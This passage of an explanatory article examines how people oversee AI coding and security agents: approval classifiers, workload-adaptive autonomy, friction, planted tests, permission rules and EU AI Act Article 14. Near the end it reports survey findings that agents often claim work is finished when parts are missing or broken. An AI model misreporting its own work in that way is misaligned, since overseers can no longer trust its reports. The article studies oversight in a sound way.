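- **Sensing** is easier because the software reads a command instead of estimating a person's mental state. It is still imperfect, partly because people disagree about risk. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes, and the cautious one rated 45 of the 125 actions safe while the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. Most alerts will also be false if dangerous commands are rare, but a needless question costs the developer only a few seconds.
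- **Unpredictability** matters less because the agent can stop and wait. The exception is a fallback in auto mode, which returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Like the General Electric reactor system, it hands work back when the automation is in difficulty, perhaps to someone who hasn't read a request for weeks.
- **Approval** isn't needed.
- **Liability** may have favoured asking the user, since a click on "approve" records that a person made the decision. With a classifier, the company's software makes it. Anthropic made the change anyway, although it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
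- **Cost** is small. The classifier uses a little extra computing for each action, and Anthropic stopped charging for it on those plans.

### Adjusting to the overseer's attention

A tool could also estimate how attentive the developer is and change what the agent may do, much as the adaptive cockpit was meant to respond to the pilot's workload. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) describes an early version for a person overseeing a fleet of delivery drones, though it changes only the display and not the drones' autonomy. The software learns when and for how long to highlight a problem, such as a faulty rotor, based on what the person has probably already seen. It was trained on simulated gaze, and tests with people are still planned.

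*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) applies the idea to a security agent on a submarine. A sailor on watch would monitor alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices while also helping to track nearby ships. Many alerts are trivial, such as outdated printer software, and some can't be fixed at sea, so the sailor learns to ignore the list. The AI would handle more alerts alone when the sailor is busy and pass on more when things are quiet.

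Conklin and colleagues rejected body sensors as too intrusive and fragile for a submarine. Their system would estimate workload from data the ship already records. More than 15 tracked contacts, for instance, or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour would count as high workload. Any sailor can check such a rule, unlike the hidden estimate that made the adaptive cockpit hard to predict. But like Hilburn's traffic-density trigger, it can't distinguish a tired sailor from a fresh one.

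Overload is the bigger problem. If the AI gets more freedom when the sailor is overloaded, the sailor checks it least at the time when, Conklin and colleagues note, a real intrusion does the most damage. They therefore estimate the risk of a cyberattack separately from workload. Minor alerts can wait during torpedo evasion with no outside connection, when workload is high but the risk is low. More alerts get through during a routine communications window, when the risk is higher and the sailor has time to review them. They call it an untested hypothesis that the ship's data can predict how well the sailor reviews alerts.

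A coding agent would need almost no added sensors, because the tool already records how many requests the developer has answered and how quickly. If the developer has approved 60 in a row in under a second each, the agent could stop until the developer has taken a break, whereas a helicopter can't stop in mid-flight. But once the software handles the approvals, the tool loses these measurements, as with height-keeping and altitude hold.

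### Making approval slower

Other designers want to make approval harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews decades of automation research and argues for "strategic points of friction", along with displays that help people regain awareness of what the agent is doing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think about a problem before or while they receive the AI's help. A coding tool might ask the developer to type a folder's name before the agent deletes it, or to say what a command will do before the "approve" button appears.

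A 2021 study of 199 people by Zana Buçinca and colleagues gives some support for designs that keep people engaged. Participants who had to ask for the AI's advice, wait for it, or make their own choice first followed wrong advice less often than those who simply got the advice with an explanation. But participants tended to like a design less the more it reduced their over-reliance, which could discourage companies that sell coding tools from using the most effective designs.

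Friction also takes time. If the developer gets 100 requests a day and each takes ten seconds longer, the delay is about 17 minutes. If only five requests reach the developer, spending a full minute on each takes five minutes. Friction is therefore practical only if the harmless requests are screened out first. Adding it to every request would probably lead more people to switch the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and the paper concludes that excessive and uninformative requests drive users to do so.

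A pause is also useless if the request doesn't contain the information the developer needs. The same paper gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. Looking at that line for ten more seconds would not reveal the script's contents. Developers may do better when they have something concrete to examine. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several types of riskier actions without scrutiny, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands.

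*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also warns that training could reinforce poor oversight. If a company trains its agent on users' decisions, careless approvals would teach it that risky actions are acceptable. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that tools not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

Adding friction to keep users engaged requires no sensors, and users can easily predict it. The main obstacle is that it takes users' time and reduces the vendor's sales. Users can also come to perform a fixed step automatically, as train drivers do with a vigilance pedal, so designers would have to vary it.

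### Planted tests and unaided work

Anthropic's experiment also shows how easily a company could plant test cases. The experiment changed only the text of the request, and approving it ran nothing dangerous. A tool could do the same every few weeks and then tell the developer that the command was fake, as airports do when they test baggage screeners. Developers would get practice, and employers would get a score for each developer.

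The experiment measured how many commands people caught, but not whether practice makes them better at catching them. A developer who has just learned that one alarming request was a planted test may suspect that the next one is too. The tests are also limited to mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

Conklin and colleagues propose a milder version, in which the system regularly sends the sailor real alerts that it could have handled itself. This wastes less of the sailor's time because checking real alerts is useful work. But most of the alerts will be harmless, so the sailor might spend an hour on forced review with no mistake to find.

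Regular unaided work is meant to prevent the loss of skill, and there is some evidence from medicine that AI can cause such a loss. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain some of the drop. The centres were already alternating between examinations with and without AI, depending on the date, so if the AI did cause the decline, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

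Manual work did help in the engine-monitoring experiments. But those experiments measured attention over a couple of hours, while the Polish study measured skill over months, so both results could be right.

About half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they already choose to work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Requiring unaided work would be expensive for the employer, who loses the agent's speed during that time and benefits only if the developer later catches a problem. None of the other obstacles seems serious.

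### Letting users set the limits

Users can also write standing rules, for example that the agent may always run tests but never delete anything. This is the closest equivalent to adaptable automation, which did well in several of the earlier comparisons.

A third group in Yan's study set rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They blocked about 40% of the seven overreaching actions, compared with 60% among people who reviewed every action. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision for later. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among the people who reviewed everything. Yan assigned some of this group separately, after the random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the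 start. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but the study doesn't show why they were more lenient.

Developers tend to give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, summarizes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Many also write rules that are broader than they look. By June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules such as "allow any Python command", which allows nearly everything because a Python program can do almost anything.

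Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and did not use more safeguards to compensate. Autonomy depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and security explained about 2%.

A more favourable reading of the same Anthropic study is that experienced users may have stopped checking each step and started watching the overall direction. They also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9% according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Both this increase and the high share of rejected plans fit that reading. But the interruptions don't show whether these users would have caught a dangerous command.

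Users face an obstacle similar to unpredictability, because they don't know what their rules will permit until the agent does it. Deciding on each handoff helped the Army aviators in USAARL's study keep track of the automation, but they had only four familiar tasks to choose between. A developer gets dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, many in a notation that is hard to read.

### Does the comparison with cockpits hold?

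Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that AI extends automation research without invalidating it. In their example, running a heating system with a neural network makes it harder to tell when the heat will come on. AI makes this familiar problem worse without changing its structure. If they are right, the poor record of adaptive automation should be a warning to anyone who wants to adapt an AI agent to its overseer.

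But several of the obstacles are much weaker for software. A manufacturer may never learn how often pilots forget to engage altitude hold, whereas Anthropic can count approvals, interruptions and broad rules every week. It announced the new default on 7 August 2026 and introduced it on 14 August. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighters away from the ground, took about thirty years to reach service. A software company can discover and change a bad design before a helicopter programme has finished its first simulator trial. However, the company that holds the data usually also sells the product, so outsiders have to trust its account.

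Work that can wait may be an even bigger advantage. If a coding agent stops at two in the morning to ask about the customer database, the developer can answer at nine. The seven-hour delay matters to firms that run agents overnight, but nothing crashes. Developers can also usually undo changes to code, and they can confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. A sandbox divides the work in a fixed way, so the system doesn't need to estimate anyone's attention. These advantages are smaller for a security agent dealing with an intruder, who can keep doing damage while the agent waits for an answer.

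Other differences make AI agents harder to supervise than an autopilot. Altitude hold works the same way from year to year, so pilots can learn its limits. An agent may change whenever the company releases a new version, which may leave a developer with an outdated sense of what it gets wrong. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that agents weaken the assumptions behind them. Even without an update, an agent that remembers earlier work is no longer quite the system that testers examined. It may also pick its own tools and start other agents to help it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that you can't really perceive what these helpers are doing.

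A coding agent's failures are also harder to notice than those of altitude hold, because the agent may report success when it has failed, while a pilot can see on the altimeter that the aircraft is at the wrong height. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers often saw agents report that work was finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often got plausible but incorrect work. A developer who only glances at the result will miss both.

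It is also unclear whether adding a person improves decisions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together generally did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together hurt performance on decisions but improved it on creative work. It also hurt when the AI was better than the person and helped when the person was better. Anthropic's classifier did far better than its testers at deciding which commands to approve, so a person adds little there. Judging a plan may be different, because the developer knows what the shop needs and the agent may not.

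Most AI products need no prior approval from a regulator, so companies can try any of these proposals. A coding agent used by a medical device company or an aircraft manufacturer is a partial exception, because the product it helps to build still needs approval. The European Union has gone furthest in making human oversight a legal duty.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in regulated products. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

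- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

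These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Ordinary coding agents fall into neither category. Many security agents are probably excluded too, because under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

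Wilson and colleagues find it legally unclear what effective oversight means, and they warn that rules of this kind can reward companies for adding a person in name only. EU data protection law, for instance, gives people certain rights only when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might avoid those rules by having a clerk sign off on every loan refusal the system makes. The EU's highest court narrowed that gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

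Article 14 does at least require designers to deal with over-reliance. But it doesn't specify how many mistakes an overseer should catch, whereas aviation rules limit how often a system may fail. A bank could produce its own figure by mixing deliberately wrong refusals into the clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk reversed.
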